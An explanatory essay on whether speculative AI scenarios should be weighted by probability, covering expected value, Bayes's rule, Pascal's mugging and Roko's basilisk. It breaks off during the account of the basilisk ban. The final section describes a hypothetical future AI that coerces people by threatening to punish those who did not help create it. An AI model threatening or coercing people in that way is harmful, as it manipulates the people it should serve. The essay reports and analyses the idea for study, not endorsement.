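# Should speculative AI scenarios be weighted by their probability?

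## Expected value, credence and what evidence does to an extraordinary claim

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing under uncertainty. For each act, it multiplies how good or bad each possible outcome would be by how likely that outcome is, adds up the results, and ranks the acts by their totals. Philosophers, economists and people who work on AI safety apply it to speculative AI scenarios, which describe futures involving AI systems that nobody has yet built and for which there is no record of past frequencies.

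Imagined scenarios in which an AI system kills one million people can differ greatly in probability. If one has a 5% chance of happening and another has a chance of one in a trillion, the expected deaths are 50,000 for the first and one millionth of a death for the second. Few people would object to a government that prepared for the first and ignored the second. But if the unlikely scenario had 50 billion times as many victims, the two would have the same expected deaths. The unlikely scenario would then kill 50 million billion people, about six million times the present world population. A writer can reach numbers of that kind by counting people not yet born. People disagree about whether multiplying probability by harm should still guide action when the numbers are this extreme.

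### The formula and the departures from it

An outcome, in this vocabulary, is everything that matters about how things turn out after an act. Its value is a number for how good or bad it is. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected value of an act A is then

EV(A) = Σ P(o if A) × V(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o if A) is the credence that o will come about if the person does A, and V(o) is the value of o.

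The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a value of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a value of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it therefore has an expected value of 5, and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a free, dry walk, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The result depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order, and a mistaken size can lead to a bad choice as easily as a mistaken probability can.

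Weighting by probability is part of the definition of expected value, so anyone who accepts the method has already agreed to do it. The dispute is with people who depart from the method, which they do in three ways.

Some people treat the mere possibility of a terrible enough outcome as sufficient reason to prevent it. This ignores how probable the outcome is, so it would justify equal precautions against both of the million-death scenarios above and against any other story in which a million people die. It is easily confused with expected value reasoning, which can also recommend acting on a tiny probability if the stakes are large enough. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B ranks above A because it saves ten people in expectation.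 Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people, also ranks above A because it too saves ten in expectation. A donor who picks Z may be making a mistake, but has taken the probability into account.

Other people dismiss a scenario because it is improbable. For the one-in-a-trillion scenario with a million deaths, dismissing it and calculating its expected value lead to the same practical advice. The two approaches differ only when the described harm is large enough to offset the low probability. Anyone who still wants to dismiss the scenario then needs a rule for when a probability is too small to count.

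Others refuse to put a number on the scenario at all, and there is a respectable case for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) recounts an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular probability that the next item will be toothpaste seems to have any support. One response is to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but a range does not by itself determine which act to choose. Suppose a person says only that the chance of the million-death scenario lies between one in a trillion and 5%. The expected toll then lies between a millionth of a death and 50,000 deaths. If that person judges each act by its lowest expected value across the range, a rule several decision theorists have proposed,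 they will plan as though the chance were 5%. If they use the most favourable figure, the scenario drops out. They must therefore defend the ends of the range and the choice of rule, each of which is about as hard to defend as a single number.

### Why multiply at all

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, sets out the two standard arguments for ranking acts by their expected value, one of which appeals to the long run. Suppose a donor faces the choice between Charity A and Charity B ten thousand times, with independent results. Choosing A every time saves 10,000 people. Choosing B every time succeeds about 100 times and saves about 100,000 people, with a negligible chance of doing worse than A over the whole series. By the law of large numbers, as the number of independent trials grows, the average gain per trial almost certainly comes close to the expected value of a single trial.

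The weakness of the long-run argument shows when there is only one trial, in which B will probably save nobody. People choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it is unclear why facts about imaginary repetitions should bear on such a choice. The law of large numbers also assumes that one trial does not affect the next, which is badly wrong for human extinction because no further trials can follow it. The number of trials needed is another difficulty, since a donor to Charity Z would have to make about 10²⁶ donations to expect a single success. A defender can reply that a lifetime contains many different gambles, which average out even though none of them recurs. This is true when the gambles are of roughly similar size, but not when the stakes of one are so large that they swamp the rest, as they are in arguments about speculative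 AI scenarios. Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail.

The other argument does not depend on repeated choices. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning any prospects with stated probabilities. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks a first lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, also ranks the first at least as high as the third. Continuity means that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which of the two the person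 prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person's preferences fix this function except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Philosophers dispute the conditions, especially completeness and independence. But even for someone who accepts all four, the theorem implies less than people often suppose, because the utility function need not match any independent measure of value such as lives saved. Consider a donor who maximises the expected square root of lives saved. Charity A scores 1 and Charity B scores 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so this donor picks A without violating any of the four conditions. In a more extreme case from Tarsney, the conditions do not even require a person to prefer a 50% chance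 of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. That seems far too lenient. An argument that you must take a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people therefore needs a premise, beyond the theorem, about how utility grows with the number of people saved.

The theorem does not by itself put a ceiling on utility either. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the four conditions allow utility to rise without limit. A ceiling follows only under added conditions, which the St. Petersburg game illustrates. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins two francs if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one franc to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. Yet Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), observed that no reasonable person would stake even five francs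 on it. Laplace's remedy came from Daniel Bernoulli: an extra franc matters less to someone who already has many, and on that basis a player with 200 francs should stake no more than nine. This works for money, but if each prize has twice the utility of the last, the expected utility is infinite again. Such a game breaks the continuity condition, because any mixture of the game and a poor prize has infinite expected utility, however small the chance of playing, and so cannot be exactly as good as a moderate prize. Someone who admits lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, and wants continuity and expected utility to hold for those too, must accept a ceiling and a floor on utility, though someone who excludes such lotteries need not.

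Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. This is reasonable in a casino, where the odds are known, but nobody knows the odds for an AI system that does not exist. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's credences from their preferences. Roughly, a person considers one event more likely than another if they would rather bet on it. Savage's conditions on these preferences make a person's credences consistent with one another, but not necessarily accurate. One person may have a credence of 5% in a scenario and another a credence of one in a trillion, and both may satisfy every condition. Choosing between them requires looking at each person's starting credence and how the evidence has changed it.

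### Bayes's rule in odds form

A prior is the credence that a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Laplace's "sixth principle" contains the rule for revising it, now known as Bayes's rule. To find the probability of a cause after observing an event, multiply the prior probability of the cause by the probability of the event under that cause, and divide by the sum of the same products for all the possible causes. If one does this for a claim and again for its denial, and then divides one result by the other, the shared denominator cancels. What remains is

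posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an example from Laplace, an urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. This result is certain if both balls are white and has a probability of one in four if only one is, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If the two possibilities started at even odds, the odds that both balls are white are now 4 to 1, which gives Laplace's answer of four fifths.

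Now take a claim with a prior of one in a million and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Multiplied by 100, they become about 1 to 10,000. The evidence was strong, it made the claim a hundred times as probable, and the claim is still almost certainly false. It takes a likelihood ratio of about a million to bring such a claim to even odds. Three separate pieces of evidence with a ratio of 100 each would do it, provided they really are separate; three newspapers that copy one report count once. (For a decision, though, the hundredfold rise matters even while the claim remains incredible, since the expected harm has also risen a hundredfold.)

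This arithmetic is the usual way to make sense of the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and Secular Frontier's blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) sets out to defend the saying on these lines. The idea is much older than the wording, and Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it to debates about miracles, in which the English clergyman Arthur Ashley Sykes was already asking for "extraordinary proof" in 1740. David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". His test was to ask which would be the greater miracle, the event or the falsehood of the testimony, and to reject the greater. This is close to setting a likelihood ratio against a prior, because testimony should persuade only if a false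 report would be more surprising than the thing reported. Laplace concluded that the more extraordinary an event, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi revived the idea in 1975, and the astronomer Carl Sagan gave it its familiar form in *Broca's Brain* (1979), while discussing levitation and visits by alien spacecraft.

### Which claims are extraordinary

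Sagan did not define "extraordinary", but it cannot mean only that a claim has a low probability, as Laplace's urns show. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black, and a witness who is right 99 times in 100 reports that someone drew the white ball. The witness is 99 times as likely to report white if the ball was white than if it was black, but the odds are still about 10,000 to 1 that the report is wrong. Laplace makes the same point in the chapter on testimony in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, where he argues that the rarer the white ball is, the more likely the report is to be false.

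Another urn holds a million numbered balls, and the same witness reports that number 475,813 came out. The prior is again one in a million, but a mistaken witness could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so a mistake would very rarely produce this one. If all the wrong numbers are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is about 99 million and the odds are 99 to 1 that the report is true. Laplace called the white ball extraordinary and the number ordinary because people sort the balls in the first urn into two classes, one of them tiny, and do not sort the numbers. Applying the saying therefore requires knowing the alternatives and how easily each could have produced the same evidence.

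How extraordinary a claim seems also depends on how it is described and what the reader already knows. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, McMahon gives the example that every minute you breathe in molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This sounds absurd, but a breath contains about 10²² molecules and the atmosphere has about 10²² times the volume of a breath, so after thorough mixing each breath should contain about one of Caesar's molecules. Someone who knows those two figures needs no new evidence to accept the claim. Background knowledge can also make an ordinary fact seem extraordinary. Deming notes that a person who had spent their whole life in the tropics might think it a violation of nature that water can turn solid.

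Deming wants a stricter definition, taken from Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it exactly, as they contradict the claim that a stone will hang in the air. Being new is not enough. Falling stones were no evidence against the aeroplane, because stones have neither wings nor engines. This definition is a useful check on people who dismiss unfamiliar ideas by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but Deming takes it too far. On his account, changing a single condition of an experiment makes earlier failures irrelevant. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, failures under similar conditions still count, to a degree that depends on how similar the conditions were. The number of observations is also the wrong measure of strength, since one result from a reliable instrument can have a larger likelihood ratio than a thousand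 careless sightings.

Claims about AI leave the same room for choice. "A computer program will kill everyone" suggests a comparison with all the programs that have killed nobody, and so a very low prior, while "People will lose control of machines more capable than they are" suggests a comparison with past meetings between groups of very different abilities, and a much higher prior. The two claims are not equivalent, and much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns the steps that lead from the second to the first. Neither comparison is evidence about a particular system, and calling either claim extraordinary does not settle which comparison is better. A sceptic may demand extraordinary evidence for catastrophe, while a worried person may demand it for the claim that people can build ever more capable machines without one. They cannot both be right that the claim they doubt has a very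 low prior, because a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to one.

### When there is no evidence

People often say that a speculative scenario has no evidence behind it, which can mean either that nobody has looked or that somebody looked and found nothing. The odds form of Bayes' rule distinguishes the two. Suppose someone has a credence of 5% that an AI system has a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal the tendency nine times in ten if present and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing is then evidence of absence, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth, and lowers the credence to about 0.5%. If the test would reveal the tendency only one time in ten, the same result lowers the credence only to about 4.5%. If nobody runs a test, the credence stays at 5%. Deming's remarks on cold fusion fit this pattern. The fact that nobody has yet produced heat that way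 does not count against cold fusion, but a long series of failures with the same apparatus would.

For an AI system that does not exist, the lack of past disasters is at most weak evidence against a future one, because people who expect a disaster and people who do not would both have predicted none so far. The lack of proof that a disaster is impossible is not evidence for it either, because that proof would be missing whether or not the disaster was coming. If no available test bears on a claim, its probability stays at the prior, and its expected value depends entirely on that prior and on the size of the outcome someone has chosen to describe.

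## Pascal's mugging: a promised payoff that grows faster than doubt

If the expected value of an untested claim depends on how large an outcome the claimant describes, the claimant has a good deal of power. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment descended from an older argument about religion, a stranger uses that power to get someone's wallet.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that people should bet that He does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets the argument out as a choice between two acts. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value, f₁, f₂ or f₃. For a person whose credence in God's existence is p,

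EV(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EV(wager against God) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃

The second total is finite, so wagering for God has the higher expected value for any p above zero, and Pascal did not have to show that God's existence was likely.

Some critics of Pascal's wager doubt that infinite utility makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy an infinite reward. Others point out that if we consider other possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, several acts have infinite expected value. Even tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has infinite expected value, since half of infinity is still infinity. Pascal's mugging is meant to show that multiplying probability by payoff can also cause trouble when the payoff is finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which develops a way to compare infinite values, concedes that large finite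 cases produce similar trouble, so a better way of handling infinity may not solve the problem.

### The offer in the alley

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the finite version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres for the 10 in his wallet does not imply the same chance of getting 20,000, because the mugger probably does not have that much money. In this case, the probability of being paid falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows.

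The mugger then claims magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal values happy days without limit and counts two as exactly twice as good as one. He gives the powers a credence of one in a quadrillion, and puts the chance that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would therefore be an even trade, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

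10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal had some reason to name a single credence for every promise before hearing how large the promise would be. A mugger who can and will deliver any amount will deliver each particular amount. So unless Pascal takes a larger promise as a further sign of lying, his credence in a particular promise cannot be lower than his credence that the mugger can and will deliver any amount. Without that exception, his credence in the promises can fall towards zero as they grow only if he gives the mugger's general power a credence of exactly zero. No evidence could then ever change his mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

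### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had named the problem two years earlier. In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated operations. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

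Yudkowsky was worried about an AI system that calculated its probabilities by a fixed rule, Solomonoff induction, which is a formal version of the preference for simpler explanations. Under this rule, each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program n bits long gets a prior of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The penalty for length is steep, and a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million. But there is no penalty for how long the program would run or how much memory it would need, and a very short program can describe a very large universe.

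*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) makes the arithmetic easier to follow by using a smaller number, with the stranger promising to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰). Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the offer is worth less than one life in expectation if the hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to specify. It plausibly does, because a full description would have to include the stranger's mind, his reasons for making the offer and the laws of the universe he comes from.

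The stranger could then promise a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. Describing this takes little more than the old description and an instruction to raise 10 to the power of the previous number. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the prior falls by a factor of about a billion, while the number of lives rises by a factor with nearly a googol zeros. For the prior to fall as fast as the number of lives rises, the description would have to grow to more than a googol bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The stranger can raise his promise in this way as often as he likes.

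Bostrom's numbers are too small by this standard, as Yudkowsky complains. He would give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low for a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days to justify paying. Bostrom's mugger could raise the offer, but to be sure of outweighing the low probability that a simplicity prior assigns, the promised number would have to be at least as large as those produced by two rounds of exponentiation, far larger than a count of anything in the visible universe.

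### When the sum does not settle

This problem can arise without a mugger. A person who considers every describable possibility already gives some credence to hypotheses on which today's choice of breakfast affects a googolplex of people.

Suppose a series of hypotheses has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and an act is worth +3, −9, +27, −81 and so on under them. The products are +1.5, −2.25, +3.375 and −5.0625, so the running total goes from 1.5 to −0.75 to 2.625 to −2.4375. Each further hypothesis is half as probable as the last but moves the total by more, so the total never settles and the act has no expected value. This can't happen when averaging predicted probabilities, because a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, but values have no such limits unless someone imposes them.

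De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that simplicity priors lead to this situation quite generally. His agent considers every computable rule that fits its observations so far, and gives each a probability no smaller than some computable function of the rule's place in a list of programs. As n increases, the largest number that any of the first n programs can output exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Utilities can therefore grow faster than probabilities shrink, and infinitely many rules each contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected-utility sum, so the sum cannot converge. A computable utility function therefore has well-defined expected values under such a prior only if it is bounded.

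De Blanc's sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Experience does not help, since any finite record of observations is compatible with infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem. This is worse than a recommendation to pay the mugger, because the agent can no longer use expected utility to compare policies at all.

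One can reject some of the theorem's assumptions. The 2009 version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about them. He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function or considering fewer hypotheses, but thinks the simplest solution may be to bound utility. That would change what the agent values. Another option is to change the decision method by ignoring tiny probabilities. Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility and still multiply it by probability has to argue that the probabilities were wrong.

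### Opposite promises and the cost of paying

Many readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post replied that the stranger might just as well do the reverse, killing the people because you paid or sparing them because you refused. The decision depends on how much paying changes the chance that they die, and if the reverse is as likely as the original threat, the two cancel.

The possible good and harm from paying have to cancel exactly, however. Suppose that before the stranger speaks you have a credence of 10⁻³⁰ that paying him would save a googol people and the same credence that it would kill a googol people. If his words are 1% more probable on the first hypothesis than on the second, the two credences now differ by about 10⁻³². Multiplying that difference by the 10¹⁰⁰ lives at stake gives an expected 10⁶⁸ lives in favour of paying. A bare assertion is very weak evidence, since a liar can easily make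 it, but a likelihood ratio of 1.01 already represents very weak evidence. Such weak evidence can sway the decision because the prior was already much too high for stakes of this size.

But his words don't obviously favour the first hypothesis. People tend to do what they announce, but as one reader pointed out, this tells us little about a being who claims not to be an ordinary person, and if he is an ordinary person, he has just told an outrageous lie for money. If you judged his words 1% more probable on the second hypothesis, you would have an equally enormous reason to refuse. The reply therefore removes the mugger's claim to the money, at least until he gives some reason to think that paying helps. But it doesn't fix the calculation, because the result now changes by 10⁶⁸ lives depending on a guess about how imaginary beings behave.

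Another reply is that once people know you give money to anyone who mentions a large enough number, more of them will come and ask. This is a good reason to refuse ordinary frauds, but it is weaker here because a thousand more muggers would cost you only 5,000 dollars, which is negligible compared with 10⁶⁸ lives. A reader of Yudkowsky's post improved the argument by pointing out that a habit of paying would interfere with your response to a real threat of the same size, if one ever came, because the money you gave the first stranger would be gone. Paying could therefore lead to a loss of the same order as refusing. But this argument doesn't help with enormous possibilities that occur to you without anyone asking for money.

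### A penalty on large influence

A more ambitious reply is to lower the prior as the stakes rise. The obvious way is to treat larger universes as less probable, and Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation. But such a rule would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. Terrible events are also not improbable just because they are terrible. Yudkowsky's example is the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation on the ground that too many people would die.

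The economist Robin Hanson proposed, more specifically, that however large the universe is, you should doubt that you in particular can decide what happens to a vast number of others in it. If a universe contains N people, only a few of them can each decide what happens to all N, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of the few is on the order of 1 in N. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* puts the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people at roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. This argument is more persuasive than most ways of lowering the probability because it rests on counting how many people could be in that position, not on a wish to keep one's wallet.

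Suppose a stranger asks for five dollars, and the same money given to an ordinary charity would save a thousandth of a life. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's story a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. If we use that figure and ignore the few extra bits needed to name a larger number, the credence with the penalty is 10⁻¹⁶ × 1/N, where N is the number of lives the stranger promises to save.

| Lives promised | Expected lives saved without the penalty | Expected lives saved with the penalty |
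|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Without the penalty, you should pay in every row, and the stranger gains by exaggerating. The penalty cancels out N, leaving the charity better by a factor of ten trillion. To change your mind, the stranger would have to produce evidence that is more than ten trillion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false.

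Without the factor of 10⁻¹⁶, the prior would be exactly 1/N, and five dollars would buy one expected life saved, which is a bargain. The sum over all possible offers would also fail to converge, since a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on would each add one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combines Hanson's penalty with the simplicity prior. The penalty also has to cover more than the number of people affected, because Bostrom's mugger offers an enormous number of happy days to Pascal alone. The same reasoning applies to days of life, since few days can each decide the fate of 10¹⁸ others, and Yudkowsky states a general version in terms of causes and effects.

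### What the penalty costs

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives. When the listener doesn't believe him, the stranger tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the universe. The listener, who has adopted the penalty, admits that the stranger has extraordinary powers but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex of people. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex. No human experience could provide that, because the chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random to fake the experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

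A physicist could face the same problem in a less dramatic form. Suppose a colleague finds a few simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy, and the equations imply that our descendants could use it to create a googolplex of people. People alive now could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would have influence over a googolplex of lives. Under the penalty, the physicist must then reject the equations, however well they fit. Dividing the influence among the hundred billion people who have ever lived makes no practical difference, because each share is still nearly a googolplex. This seems to me the most serious objection to the penalty, since we should judge a theory of dark energy by what telescopes record.

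Yudkowsky found a partial repair. Suppose the prior is 1/N and the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion. The probability rises to a billion divided by N, and the expected number of lives saved becomes a billion, so the listener should hand over the five dollars. The response is proportional to the evidence and does not depend on the number promised. But the listener pays while virtually certain that the stranger is lying, and Yudkowsky was uneasy about that. He said he would take the hole in the sky as a sign that his prior had been wrong, and would start again. The stranger must actually produce the hole, he added, because asking someone to imagine it is not evidence. This is sensible advice for someone who chose the wrong prior, but it does not say what the right one would have been, and Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open".

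Hanson's penalty is much less restrictive when the numbers are large but less extreme. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth so far are in a position to decide whether it does. The prior chance of finding oneself in such a group is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Evidence worth 226 bits would overcome that, and he thinks ordinary experience of life on Earth supplies far more, unless great numbers of simulated people are having the same experience. So the penalty is not a general proof that nobody alive today has a large influence on the future.

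The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* (2023) defends priors that fall as the size of one's possible effects grows, on the grounds that refusing the mugger is obviously rational. It acknowledges that such priors still permit some long shots and that strong evidence could bring the problem back. Others accept the calculation and would pay the mugger. Their best argument, given in the EA Forum entry, is that human brains cannot represent such large numbers, so the feeling that paying is absurd deserves little weight. That may be a good reason to discount the feeling, but de Blanc's result does not depend on the feeling.

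### A mugger and a warlord

All these replies assume that the problem with the mugger's offer lies in the probability and size of the payoff. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, doubts this and compares two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would accept the warlord's and refuse the man's.

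The example needs to be changed because its two cases differ in probability. If the warlord's medicine would save five million children, the expected values are equal only if the snow is 200 million times as probable as the spell, so a rule that ignored the smaller probability would be enough to distinguish the cases. Suppose instead that the man promises to save the same five million children by magic, and you think the spell is exactly as likely to work as the snow is to fall. Many people would probably still feel that they could refuse him but not her, but the stakes and odds are now the same, so neither explains the difference.

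Kaczmarek explains that snow in Los Angeles would be a familiar kind of surprise, while a working spell would force you to discard your understanding of how the world works. A run of ten heads is improbable in the first way, since ordinary coins can produce it. He first proposes that a person may ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their model of the world.

He then shows that this goes wrong when the person is unsure which model is right. Suppose someone finds two rival theories of quantum gravity equally credible, and has built a device in their garage that will destroy the world if the first is true and do nothing if the second is true. The disaster is wildly far-fetched on the second theory, but it would still be mad to switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore revises the rule so that a person may ignore an outcome only if the models that allow it together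 receive a tiny share of the person's credence. Under the revised rule, a person may ignore the spell but must still consider the snow.

The revised rule has an advantage over Hanson's penalty, because seeing a hole in the sky could raise your credence in models that include magic, and you would then have to take the man seriously. Until then, you can refuse him however large a number he names. But the rule still requires a credence threshold below which you can ignore a model, and a way to decide what counts as one model. A sceptic could treat the warlord's honesty as a separate, very improbable model and ignore her too. Kaczmarek accepts that she may be lying, and claims only that the rule stops a swindler from compensating for an implausible story with a larger reward.

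### When the claim comes with reasons

People now use "Pascal's mugging" for almost any appeal with very high stakes, and Yudkowsky has said this makes him regret inventing the term. High stakes do not make a probability low. A 1% chance of an event that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive means an expected toll of 80 million, which is enough to take the event seriously without invoking a number like a googolplex.

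The mugger can also name any number he likes, but someone arguing from data usually cannot. A warning about everyone now alive involves at most eight billion deaths. If your five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, you can decline to spend them on preventing the disaster when you think they would lower its probability by less than about one in eight trillion, and nobody can change that answer by naming a larger death toll. Someone who adds future generations can name much larger numbers, but must then give some reason to think that those people could exist and that the payment would help them.

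When a claim comes with an argument, a listener can check the premises, look for observations that would be far more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and may be able to use the same reasoning to judge whether a proposed act would help or do harm. The mugger's assertion allows none of this. But a claim backed by an argument can still lead to the same problem. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who appeals not to magic but to research about humanity's long-term potential and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. If a listener has weighed that research and still thinks the chance of making a difference is minuscule, so that only the vast number of future lives makes the payment look worthwhile, the decision is much like the one Pascal faced in the alley. Whether AI safety work is like that depends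 on how likely the work is to change the outcome, and the thought experiment contains no information about that likelihood.

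## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an AI that does not exist

In July 2010, a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded, that a powerful AI might one day punish people for not having helped to create it, and that anyone who could foresee this already had a reason to obey. Unlike Bostrom's mugger, who makes a demand in person, this AI does not exist and has made no threat. The argument is called "Roko's basilisk", after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts a person in danger.

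### The argument

In the form in which people usually retell it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI. In Roko's version it is benevolent, and would want to have existed sooner, because people whom it could have saved die every day.
2. This AI will punish people who knew that it was possible and did not do all they could to help.
3. The prospect of punishment gives people now a reason to help.
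4. So anyone who understands this should help.

The AI would have no obvious reason to punish anyone, since punishment cannot change what people have already done. Roko's answer came from decision theory. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, a wiki page on the affair, explains it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, you should defect, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that takes such correlations into account, under which both copies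 should cooperate, even if they are far apart in space or time.

Roko applied this to an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob, who will do things Alice hates unless she has left him a large sum of money. If Alice knows Bob's exact program, she knows what he will do, so his threat can work before he exists. If Bob reasons causally, he will see that punishing Alice cannot change what she did, and Alice can see this in his program and keep her money. If he takes correlations into account, he may carry out the threat, because being the sort of agent who punishes makes Alice more likely to pay. His motive to punish therefore depends on her being likely to give in.

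Roko concluded that people should avoid building rather than help build the kind of AI Yudkowsky then had in mind, which would act on what humanity would want after further reflection. He also proposed an escape for worried donors, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, which is critical of the forum. They could buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings, on the theory that the ticket wins in some branch of a quantum universe.

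### The ban and the legend

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the topic. The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument famous. It also removed the replies that might have reassured frightened readers. Outsiders had to guess what the forum's members believed, and many assumed they accepted the argument.

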